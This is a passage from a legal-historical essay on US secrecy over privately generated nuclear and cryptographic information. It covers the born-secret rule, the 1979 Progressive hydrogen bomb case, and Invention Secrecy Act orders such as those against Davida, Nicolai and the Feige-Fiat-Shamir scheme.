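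American law could apply to an Australian invention because the statutory definition has no geographical limit, and the Act's section on foreign atomic programmes implies that it covers work done abroad. Enforcement there is much harder, because an American court has little power over an engineer who discusses the process in Australia. But a company that wants to use an enrichment process in the United States needs American licences, and usually American partners, so it has a strong reason to cooperate even if the legal claim over its original research is weak.

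The Department of Energy rewrote Part 1045 in December 2018. Its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which announced the changes, moved the provision on private information to a new section but kept the power to classify such information. Under the current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, the same two officials must still decide personally. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but does not have to reveal any details.

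The provision imposes duties only on officials, not on private authors. However, the general rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. Under these rules, officials presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of the department's classification office has assessed it.

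The conflict between the written decision and the born-secret rule could affect whether a researcher has broken the law. Suppose a start-up invents a new way to enrich uranium, and one of its engineers describes it at a conference before the Secretary has heard of it. She has disclosed Restricted Data if the method was secret from the beginning, but not if private information becomes secret only when the Secretary signs a decision. Even in the first case, prosecutors would still have to prove her state of mind.

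The second reading is much fairer to the engineer, because it would let her find out what she is forbidden to say. But the first reading fits the statute better, and a regulation cannot repeal a statute. So a cautious company would ask the department before letting her speak, even though the provision on private information does not require this.

The sanctions in Part 1045 itself pose little threat to most outsiders. People whose knowing, wilful or negligent violations cause information to be misclassified can face anything from a reprimand to criminal penalties. Other violations may lead to administrative sanctions, which have little effect on someone without a government job or contract. To punish a private author for publishing, the government would probably have to rely on the Atomic Energy Act.

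The regulation was still in force on July 9, 2026, and the online Code of Federal Regulations listed Part 1045 as changed within the previous two weeks. That edition still required a written decision for information generated by "persons in the United States", a phrase that does not clearly cover research done in Australia.

Private enrichment companies today work on a subject at the centre of the Restricted Data definition. Most fusion companies are probably further from it, but one using lasers and fuel pellets could run into the same problem as KMS. Even after Hazel O'Leary's releases on laser fusion, such a company can't be sure it will be allowed to publish its next result, because officials can still classify new findings in a declassified field.

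Outsiders now also have less information about how officials use these powers. In the 2018 revision, the Department of Energy dropped an annual report on its classification decisions, saying it had received only one request for the report since 1997.

### Who complied

The businesses in these cases had practical reasons to cooperate. The centrifuge companies had started with government permits and would have needed licences to enrich uranium. KMS wanted to continue its research without a legal fight, and Brueckner wanted a patent. Rotow needed none of these things, so the department had little to bargain with.

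The sample is small and probably skewed, because a company that quietly gave up an idea, or developed it without telling the Commission, would be unlikely to appear in the official history.

*Scientific American* doesn't fit the pattern either. It needed no licence to print an article by the physicist Hans Bethe in 1950, but it deleted the sentences that the Commission objected to. Quist says that it also destroyed the printing plates for that material and 3,000 printed copies of the magazine. Some people will comply because they trust the government's judgement or fear what might happen if they don't.

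A company that wants to make money from an invention usually has to deal with the government for years, while a writer only has to publish once. In 1979, *The Progressive* refused to cut its article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist describes the resulting case as the only time the government took an uncooperative private party to court over Restricted Data.

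## What did the Progressive hydrogen bomb case decide?

The *Progressive* case decided little, despite its fame. In March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and his order stayed in force for half a year. The government then dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so no higher court has decided whether the judge was right.

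### How Morland wrote the article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors believed that secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear weapons, and in 1978 they asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to investigate. Morland was a former Air Force officer who had taken a few science courses in college and had no security clearance.

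In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe Morland's six months of research. All four writers were physicists at Argonne, a laboratory that the Department of Energy funds, and they sided with the magazine in the case. Morland read encyclopedias and the *Congressional Record*, interviewed officials and scientists, and toured weapons plants on visits the department had arranged. During a talk in a University of Alabama dormitory, he asked whether anyone knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and a student gave a partly right answer. The public version of Morland's affidavit at first left that answer out.

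Two government witnesses swore that he must have had "a great deal of guidance" from people with access to secret designs. The government never proved this, and in September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

The magazine's managing editor, Sam Day, sent drafts to several reviewers, including the four Argonne physicists. The physicists found serious errors, no numbers that a designer could use, and a couple of ideas that were new to them. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably come up with the same ideas. One of them, George Stanford, still had doubts and told Day that the article might take away some of the bomb's mystique and prompt someone to start research they would not otherwise have begun.

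Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He urged the magazine not to print the article, and when the editors refused, he gave his copy to the Department of Energy.

### The government goes to court

Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) describes what happened next. On February 27 the magazine itself sent the department a copy of the article, with a letter asking officials to check its technical accuracy. The department's general counsel telephoned on March 1 to say that the article contained Restricted Data and to ask the editors not to publish it. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret parts, which made up about a fifth of the text. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained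 a restraining order. The government sued the following day.

The government had to rely on the Atomic Energy Act because President Carter's order on ordinary classification, quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, did not cover independent research like Morland's.

The government's lawyers therefore argued openly that nuclear information was born secret. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quotes their brief, which said that parts of the article would be Restricted Data even if they were Morland's "original work product". James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, expected the theory to surprise most of his readers.

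Warren granted a temporary restraining order on March 9. At the hearing he said he would hesitate for a long time before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. Much of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances to read it, but Morland and the editors refused them because they would have had to promise silence. The lawyers then could not tell their clients what the government's evidence was.

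The press was slow to support the magazine. On March 11 *The New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", but two weeks later it had turned against the government. Goodale himself suggested on March 23 that it might be wiser not to push the case to a final decision. He thought the born-secret theory was dangerous, but he was more afraid that conservative courts would make it law in a case with such unsympathetic facts.

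### Warren's reasoning

A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until a trial. Warren had to consider whether the government was reasonably likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without an order, how the harms to each side compared, and what the public interest required. He decided them from written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. The American Civil Liberties Union had suggested a panel of independent experts, but Warren thought this would only give him more opinions.

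Warren began with the Act's offence of communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data. He said he was "convinced" that these verbs include publishing in a magazine, but gave no reasons.

Goodale had argued the opposite three days earlier. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government had relied on a section of the Espionage Act that punishes people who "communicate" defence information. The trial judge found that Congress had deliberately left publishing out of that section, because other sections of the same law mention it. Justice William Douglas agreed. Goodale thought the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had probably copied the Espionage Act, so "communicate" should mean the same in both.

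The comparison is good but incomplete, because the Atomic Energy Act also contains the word "discloses", which the Espionage Act section does not. Printing something in a magazine clearly discloses it, so Warren was probably right on this point, but he should have explained why.

Warren then asked whether the article contained anything secret. The magazine said everything in the article was public or easy to work out. Warren relied heavily on a government witness, the physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design ideas in the manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Warren read the material himself and agreed that some ideas "vital to the operation" of the bomb were not in the public realm.

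Warren found that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, an oversight that nobody noticed for about a year. He answered the argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that time can matter a great deal, as it had when Hitler's rockets arrived too late to change the war.

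Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers in three ways. The Papers described events from three to twenty years earlier. The government had shown little harm from publishing them beyond embarrassment. In the Progressive case, unlike the earlier one, Congress had authorized injunctions by statute, which Warren called the "most vital difference".

The judge also held, though he did not need to, that the government had met Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, so an injunction would be justified even without a statute. This is the most far-reaching part of the opinion because it does not depend on the Atomic Energy Act and could apply to research in any field.

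It is also the least convincing part. Warren left out Stewart's word "surely" when he stated the test, and at one point he wrote of a "likelihood" of injury instead. He found that the article "could" let a country move faster and "could" reduce the time it needed, but he concluded in his last finding that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' programmes.

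The best defence of that last finding is that Warren treated the speeding-up itself as the harm. A foreign designer learns something on the day he reads the article, even if the bomb comes ten years later. But by that standard almost any useful technical paper does immediate harm, so the word "immediate" would rule out almost nothing.

Warren also compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, the exception the Supreme Court had allowed in *Near v. Minnesota*. Although the country was not at war in 1979, he argued that a nuclear war could begin without warning, so there might be no time to block publication after one started.

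### Weighing two mistakes

A comparison of the two ways he could be wrong seems to have persuaded Warren most. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, and he acknowledged that his order would be the first of its kind in American history, as far as he knew. But a later court could correct that mistake. If he wrongly allowed publication, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no one could undo. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

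The argument has some force, because a small chance of an enormous and permanent loss can justify considerable caution, and asking a monthly magazine to wait does comparatively little harm.

But Warren compared only how bad the two outcomes were and whether anyone could undo them, not how likely they were. For the article to lead to annihilation, some government would have to want a hydrogen bomb, possess atomic bombs and the industry to go further, lack the ideas in the article, believe them, finish its weapon earlier as a result, and then use that weapon to start a war it would not otherwise have started. Warren's findings cover perhaps half of these steps, and only as possibilities.

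If a judge ignored how likely the deaths were, this method would let the government win whenever the judge could imagine enough of them. The Pentagon Papers test seems designed to prevent that.

Warren added that he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. DeVolpi and colleagues disagreed, because they thought people could not judge arms control proposals without understanding the basic concepts. Yet their first reaction to the draft had been much closer to Warren's, since they had felt that Morland could make his case against secrecy with far less specific comments on the bomb.

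Warren first offered the parties an alternative to an injunction, in which a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge would try for ten days to settle what to delete from the article. The magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from that week. Warren then granted the injunction and told the magazine to account for every copy of the article and lock up its notes, sketches and tapes.

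### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government conceded that some of the information was public. Its better argument was that a compilation can reveal what its parts do not.

Suppose ten published articles each guess at a different way to make a machine work, and one guess is right. A reader of all ten still doesn't know which one to believe. Someone who picks out the right guess and explains how it fits with two other correct ideas has given that reader something new, even if every sentence in the explanation has been published before. Warren made the same point using the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the people who saw the photograph could have done the calculation.

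The magazine replied by citing an Espionage Act case in which Judge Learned Hand held that once information is public, nobody gives a foreign country an advantage by "condensing and rearranging it". Scientists supporting the magazine also thought the synthesis was easy. One of them, on the editorial board of the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, swore that a person with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the basic principles in the article. His statement appears in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own selection from the affidavits. But Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded.

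In a broader objection, Goodale wrote that all invention combines facts that are already public, so a rule against dangerous combinations is a rule against thinking in certain fields. He noted that the government's theory would also have allowed it to stop a Princeton student's well-known thesis on how to make an atomic bomb.

This is a good reason to worry about how far the compilation argument could extend, but it doesn't show that compilations are harmless. The government was right that selecting and connecting facts can add information. How much it adds depends on whether the reader has reason to trust whoever selected them, and Morland was a freelance writer with little scientific training.

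The lawsuit undermined its own purpose because, to win, the government had to swear that Morland was right. One of its weapons physicists stated that nobody had previously published a correct description of the American design, and that Morland's article went far beyond any other in identifying it. In a sealed memorandum, the government admitted that by suing it had confirmed the article as "essentially correct". DeVolpi and colleagues thought that without this confirmation the material would have had almost no value to another country.

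### The secret gets out

All four Argonne physicists had submitted statements to the court, and the government's statements alarmed them. In April they wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that officials had confirmed a secret in public affidavits. Glenn's staff took about a month to send the letter to the Department of Energy, which classified it. In June *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed the letter in defiance of a government order.

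By then the magazine had better evidence. The document Dmitri Rotow had found in the public library at Los Alamos was a 1956 weapons report. It was one of two reports that officials had declassified by mistake and left on open shelves for several years. The government agreed in writing that the other report, from 1958, revealed all three concepts it was trying to keep secret. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

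Warren refused on June 15. In his second *Progressive* opinion (1979), he reasoned that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the government could change its mind if further release would endanger national security. Officials had taken the reports off the shelves as soon as they noticed the mistake. The newspaper and magazine articles the defendants produced were too vague and speculative to count.

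The ruling is hard to reconcile with the precedent the judge cited. In 1975 an appeals court had held that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, because readers discount rumours but believe officials. The Los Alamos reports were official documents, and officials had declassified them. That seems to count as official disclosure, even though it was unintentional.

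Warren also could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. He called the question "a matter of conjecture" and found no proof that the injunction had become useless. But the government bears the burden of justifying a prior restraint, so doubt about whether the information was still secret should have counted in the magazine's favour.

The magazine meanwhile wanted a quick appeal, but its lawyers had made this difficult. They had proposed an 89-day schedule for written arguments and then asked for three more weeks. They did not press for a faster hearing until June 15, four days before the appeals court's summer recess. The U.S. Supreme Court (1979) refused on July 2 to order a faster hearing, because the magazine had given up any right to one by its own delay. Justices White and Brennan dissented because they thought courts should review an order against publication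 without unnecessary delay, whatever the lawyers had done.

When the appeals court in Chicago heard the case in mid-September, the government argued for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune*, which did not usually support left-wing causes, called this argument "particularly disturbing" in an age when so many public disputes are technical.

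The judges never had to answer that question. Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had once run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified would win. In late August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing a design he had worked out himself, without having seen Morland's article. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had given away more.

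The department classified Hansen's letter and obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, which planned to print it. On September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter. The *Tribune* had also told the government it would publish parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it.

The government dropped the case the next day, saying that Hansen's letter had made the secret public. In June it had maintained that a report's years on a library shelf had not made its contents public. The two situations differ because a librarian can take a report off the shelf, but nobody can collect every copy of a newspaper.

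DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that the government had another motive for withdrawing: the case was going badly, and it wanted to keep its interpretation of the Atomic Energy Act intact. They were hardly neutral, but the magazine's behaviour fits their account. In The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the editors said they were "vigorously resisting" the government's attempt to have the case declared moot, because they wanted a ruling. They also objected to its request to keep some court papers permanently secret.

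They did not get the ruling they wanted. The restraint on publication had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H Bomb Case*, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

### What precedent remains

The case left almost no binding law. A decision by one district judge does not bind other judges, and a preliminary injunction decides only who is likely to win. The entry for the appeal in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), consists of the word "dismissed". The Supreme Court ruled only on the timetable.

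Warren's two opinions are still in the law reports. Government lawyers can cite them as persuasive authority that disclosure includes publishing, that the Act was not too vague to apply to this magazine, and that a court may block the publication of technical information that could speed up another country's weapons programme. Opposing lawyers would answer that Warren never held a trial and that the government abandoned the case instead of defending his order on appeal.

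The opinions support the born-secret rule less strongly than people often assume. Warren quoted the definition of Restricted Data and applied it to Morland. He assumed that Congress had meant the definition to include ideas that private people develop on their own, and did not discuss the question, which had troubled the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyers for twenty years.

The case may matter more as an example of what the government can do in practice. The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that the restraint had been in force for six months and that no dismissal could change this. He warned that other administrations could point to it. A government that expects to lose may still think it worth suing to delay publication for six months. But officials who remember the case also know that it made Morland famous and led Hansen to write his letter.

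### Is the born-secret rule constitutional?

No court has decided this, so the arguments have to stand on their own.

The first objection is that the rule is too vague and too broad. The law professor Mary Cheh attributed most of the vagueness to the word "concerning" in the definition. A brief from several news organisations asked whether anyone could legally describe the explosion at Hiroshima, since a description would be data about the use of an atomic weapon. The government can answer that the crime also requires reason to believe that disclosure will cause harm, and a history of Hiroshima would not meet that condition.

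That answer works much better for Hiroshima than for Morland. The government claimed that Morland and the editors had reason to believe the article was harmful because officials had told them so. This is partly fair, since someone who was specifically warned can hardly complain of surprise. But it is also the Catch-22 that Cheh described, because officials can supply an element of the offence simply by giving a warning.

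The defendants did not dispute that the government could prosecute them after publication, but they argued that the Act could not support a prior restraint unless the government also met the Pentagon Papers test. The best reply is that judges should defer to Congress, which had studied nuclear weapons and expressly authorised injunctions. Justice White had left that argument open in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971.

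Congress never made a judgement about anything like Morland's article. It made an entire subject secret, including harmless facts, and let officials decide what to release. A court that defers to Congress here therefore defers in practice to the officials who have not yet released the information.

DeVolpi and colleagues supported secrecy for weapons and wanted better protection for facts that nobody can deduce, such as measurements from nuclear tests, which a country can get only by running an expensive and visible test programme. But they saw no security reason to extend the law to ideas that scientists can work out from public sources, since foreign scientists can do the same.

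One reply is that an idea can be called "deducible" whether working it out takes an afternoon or a decade. Warren pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American one. That may be because the ideas were hard to work out or because the factories were hard to build. The physicists thought a country starting from Morland's article would still need a development effort costing billions of dollars, which suggests that the obstacle was the factories.

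A court might avoid the constitutional question by holding that the Act covers only information with some link to the government's programme. Judges often read an unclear statute in the way that avoids constitutional problems, and the history printed in the House committee's 1980 report offers some support for this narrower reading, including an Attorney General's doubts and Congress's silence about private research. But the Act's words "all data" are fairly clear, and Congress held hearings after the *Progressive* case without changing them.

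The born-secret rule looks hard to defend as a basis for stopping publication of independent work when the government has not shown serious and imminent harm. If the government can show such harm, it may not need the rule, as Warren said. The rule is easier to defend as part of a criminal law, especially against someone who deliberately passes a weapon design to a foreign government.

### Did the article help anyone build a bomb?

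There seems to be no public evidence that any country learned something from Morland's article. This is only limited reassurance, because a country that had would have no reason to announce it.

Few countries could have benefited from the article. A country would have needed atomic bombs already, a large industry and a reason to want a bigger weapon, and DeVolpi and colleagues thought an atomic bomb was destructive enough for most small countries. India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea did so in the 2010s, though experts have disputed whether the devices were hydrogen bombs. Both announcements came so long after 1979 that any help from the article is hard to describe as immediate. If either country's scientists read Morland, they could also have read Hansen's letter and the affidavits in which the American government had vouched for Morland's accuracy.

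## How do secrecy orders on patent applications work?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose an invention once someone has applied for a patent on it. They don't need a judge's approval, which the government needed to stop *The Progressive*.

Congress first allowed such orders in 1917, for wartime only, and revived them in 1940. The 1951 Act continued them in peacetime, although the House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that Congress had never explained why peacetime secrecy was necessary. For decades, agencies didn't have to justify keeping individual orders, because an order issued during a national emergency lasted until six months after the emergency ended. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 formally continued until 1978, so the yearly reviews that the Act requires in normal times began only in 1979.

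### From application to order

Staff with security clearances screen patent applications against lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes the 1971 list, which included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable rafts. When the US government released the 2009 list, it blacked out almost everything except the main headings. The current list is classified, so inventors can't check whether their work is on it. Britain released its own list in 2008 with few deletions, which makes the American secrecy look excessive.

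If the government has a property interest in an invention, the patent office issues a secrecy order when the agency concerned says that disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the office shows the application to the defence agencies if it thinks disclosure might be harmful, and issues an order only if one of them concludes that it "would" be. Officials call these private applicants "John Does".

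The stricter wording gives a John Doe little protection, because the test is the agency's own opinion and the patent office cannot refuse. But few applications receive secrecy orders. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 were already marked as classified when they arrived.

The agencies have about six months to act, because after that an applicant can usually file abroad without permission. Filing an American invention abroad sooner requires a licence, and an inventor who files without one can lose the American patent.

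The USPTO manual's *120 Secrecy Orders* describes three types of order. Type I mainly controls exports, and lets the inventor do business at home and apply for patents in 18 allied countries. Type II requires companies with a Defense Department security agreement to treat the invention like other classified material. Under Type III, the inventor needs written permission to tell anyone new about the invention, though the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this restriction.

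The order covers the invention itself, in any form. In 1980 the patent office maintained that an inventor could not escape the order by abandoning the application. The inventor must also warn any American in the United States who already knows about the invention. If a foreigner knows, the inventor must not mention the order to them and must report their name to the patent office.

### Appeals and compensation

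An inventor can petition the patent office to lift or loosen an order. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) explains that the office passes the petition to a defence agency, which makes the decision. After a refusal the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and each time the patent office rescinded the order before the Secretary ruled.

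Meanwhile the office continues to examine the application. If it finds the invention patentable, it suspends the case, and the inventor can start claiming compensation from the agency that asked for the order. Under the U.S. Code, an agency that can't reach a settlement may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair. The inventor can then sue for more.

The House committee called the inventor's right to compensation "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and had denied ten of them. An inventor has to prove what the invention would have earned, but can't show it to customers to find out. The defence agencies also argued that if the government was the only possible customer and didn't use the invention, the inventor had lost nothing.

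Large companies with radar patents did better. In 1961, International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million for past claims, plus future licence fees. But its claim was about the government's use of the invention, so the payment isn't evidence that the government pays inventors well for keeping inventions secret.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists publishes the patent office's figures. The figures for 2007 to 2017 come from its posts *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007), *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013), *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016) and *Invention Secrecy 2017* (2017), and the figures for 2020 to 2024 come from its *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For 2025, a recorded interview, *Your patent sucks*, gives the total and the number of John Doe orders, and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page with figures later than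 its date, gives the numbers of new and rescinded orders. These two sources are less authoritative, but their numbers fit the 2024 total exactly.

| Fiscal year | In force at end of year | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,002 | – | – | 53 |
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
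| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

No figures for fiscal 2026 seem to be public yet. The number of orders in force keeps rising because agencies renew most orders and rescind few. It now exceeds the 6,149 in force at the end of 1958.

Private inventors receive only a small share of secrecy orders. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and none was a "John Doe" order, the kind imposed on private inventors. The number of John Doe orders varies so much from year to year that it may partly reflect how officials label applicants.

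No secrecy order on an AI method is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the statistics list agencies and types of order but not subjects. The NSA requested only two new orders in the five years to 2024, so it does not seem to be using the system much against cryptography now, though it used it more freely in 1978.

### Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The university system's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order, which the NSA had requested. The order included no reason and no instructions for appealing.

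Davida found the secrecy order almost impossible to obey. He first heard about it on the telephone, while several students waited in his office and listened. He was supposed to name everyone who had received a copy of his technical report, but his department's secretary may already have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it.

The National Science Foundation had supported his research with a grant, so he wasn't a purely private inventor. It was unclear whether the limited rights the government gets from such funding count as a property interest under the Act.

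The university's chancellor complained to the foundation, and the newspapers picked up the story. On June 15 Davida received a one-paragraph notice that the order was over. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later told the House committee that the order had been a well-meant attempt to hold a line "that had clearly already been passed by". He also said a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. This explanation is plausible, but the agency might not have noticed its mistake without the publicity.

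Carl Nicolai and three partners built a voice scrambler, the Phasorphone, in a Seattle garage. Reason's *Data Privacy* traces the idea to a 1960 article in *Analog* magazine. The Phasorphone used an irregular wave that only a receiver with the matching code could follow, unlike the regular wave of an ordinary radio signal, which anyone can tune in to. The partners planned to sell it for about $200, when comparably secure devices cost thousands.

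They too applied in October 1977 and received an order the following April. The NSA's general counsel told them that the reasons were classified. When they hired a consultant in Washington, they had to ask the patent office for permission to tell him about their invention. The office told them at one point that the Army was responsible for the order, although the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy.

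After months without progress, they went to the press, and *Science* reported the case in September. Senator Warren Magnuson asked the Secretary of Commerce to give them a hearing, but they never got one. On October 11 the patent office lifted the order. The NSA said the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", and Inman told the committee that his staff had disagreed about whether the device was a threat at all.

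The partners got their American patent in 1980. When the order ended, they had only a few days left to apply for foreign patents, and they could afford to file only in Canada. They had spent $33,000 on developing the device and about $30,000 on lawyers.

### The zero-knowledge order

Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, invented a way to prove your identity without revealing the secret that proves it. In a simplified version of the scheme, everyone uses the same public number *n*, the product of two large primes that nobody knows. You choose a secret number *s* and publish the remainder when you divide *s*² by *n*. Finding *s* from that remainder is as hard as factoring *n*.

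To identify yourself, you pick a random number *r* and send the remainder when you divide *r*² by *n*. The checker then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you send *r*, and if tails, you send *r* times *s*. The checker tests either answer by squaring it and comparing the remainder with the numbers you already revealed.

An impostor can prepare an answer for heads or for tails, but not both, because anyone with both answers could divide one by the other and get *s*. Each round therefore catches an impostor half the time, and after twenty rounds the chance of escaping detection is below one in a million. The checker never learns *s* because the random *r* hides it.

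Landau explains in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the real scheme used several secrets at once and was about a hundred times faster than rivals based on RSA, the best-known public-key cipher. This speed made it practical for credit cards and identity cards with a chip.

The institute's patent application of July 9, 1986 mentioned "potential military applications", so the patent office had to show it to all the defence agencies. On January 6, 1987, three days before the six-month deadline, the office issued a secrecy order at the Army's request.

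By then the three had lectured on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, and presented it at two large conferences in California. Shamir was surprised to get the letter in Israel, where he was born and educated. He told an Associated Press reporter that the letter threatened him with two years in jail. Outerbridge (1987) copied the interview to an internet discussion group in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* and suggested that readers write to the institute for the paper.

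Shamir also had to tell the organisers of a conference in New York to destroy their copies of a paper he had submitted. The organisers alerted colleagues, and several computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA. The patent office rescinded the order within two days but did not officially inform Shamir for another month and a half.

The official reason was that the inventors were not Americans. Defense Department spokesmen said that the Army would not have asked for the order if it had known that they were foreign or that the work was already public. Shamir believed that the NSA had intervened, and thanked it in his conference talk. The NSA declined to comment. The agency had little reason to want the order, since the scheme proves who someone is and does not hide messages.

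The same mistake should be less likely now, because under current regulations the patent office does not show defence agencies any applications for inventions made outside the United States.

### Why the system has lasted

No court has ruled on whether the Act violates the First Amendment. By 1980 the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking a secrecy order, and a Justice Department witness declined to tell the House committee whether the Act was constitutional.

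The government's best defence of secrecy orders is probably that the inventor has asked for a patent, which is a legal monopoly, and the state can attach conditions to granting one. This would easily justify withholding the patent. It is a much weaker reason for banning the inventor from discussing the idea, especially if the ban continues after the inventor has given up on the patent. Such a ban is a prior restraint, and officials impose it without the hearing that even *The Progressive* got.

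But very few people are in a position to make that argument. Most orders cover inventions made with government support, and a defence contractor has little reason to sue its main customer. A private inventor under an order can't explain the case in public without breaking the law. When Davida and Nicolai did attract attention, the government withdrew their orders, so their cases never tested the Act in court.

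Compensation also turns a dispute about speech into one about money. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force after their secrecy order had ended. They sought compensation and argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. In 2015 a federal court in Michigan refused to hear the free-speech claim because the restriction was over. The Air Force then settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

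Nestor concludes that an inventor has to bring this challenge while the order is still in force. The government can then argue that the evidence is too secret for a court to hear, or end the dispute by lifting the order.

Farag asked for a secrecy order on his own uranium enrichment process, and sued the Defense and Energy departments when they refused. In 2007 a judge held that he had no standing, because the danger from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized". The judge was deciding whether Farag had suffered an injury, not whether an agency may worry about what a foreign government could read, so Nestor's view that the ruling calls all secrecy orders into question seems too strong.

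### Inventors who never file

The Act does not restrict someone who doesn't apply for a patent. Inman said that if Davida had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

US law lets an American inventor publish an invention and apply for a patent up to a year later, by which time a secrecy order would usually be pointless. However, early publication can rule out patents in China and parts of Europe. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 made this loophole worse by giving inventors a reason to publish before their rivals. The reform may have had that effect, but the one-year grace period is older than the reform.

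Some methods may not be worth patenting, or may not qualify for a patent. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers doubted that anyone could patent a cryptographic algorithm. A company can also keep a method as a trade secret. This suits officials if the company guards the secret well, but they have no say over whom the company tells.

Nicolai's group took this route with their next product, Cryptext, a pocket-sized encryption device for home computers. They removed the identifying numbers from its components, sealed the components in epoxy to make them hard for competitors to copy, and never applied for a patent. They began selling it in 1979 for $299. The following January, the State Department wrote to them that they would need a licence to export it, but nobody could use the Invention Secrecy Act to stop them from selling it in the United States.

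## How did the NSA come to review academic cryptography before publication?

In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing important work in cryptography. Secrecy orders could not stop those who published without applying for patents, and no law clearly allowed the NSA to stop them. The agency tried to influence their grants and considered asking Congress for more power, but in the end it had to ask researchers to submit their papers voluntarily for review before publication.

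### The end of the near-monopoly

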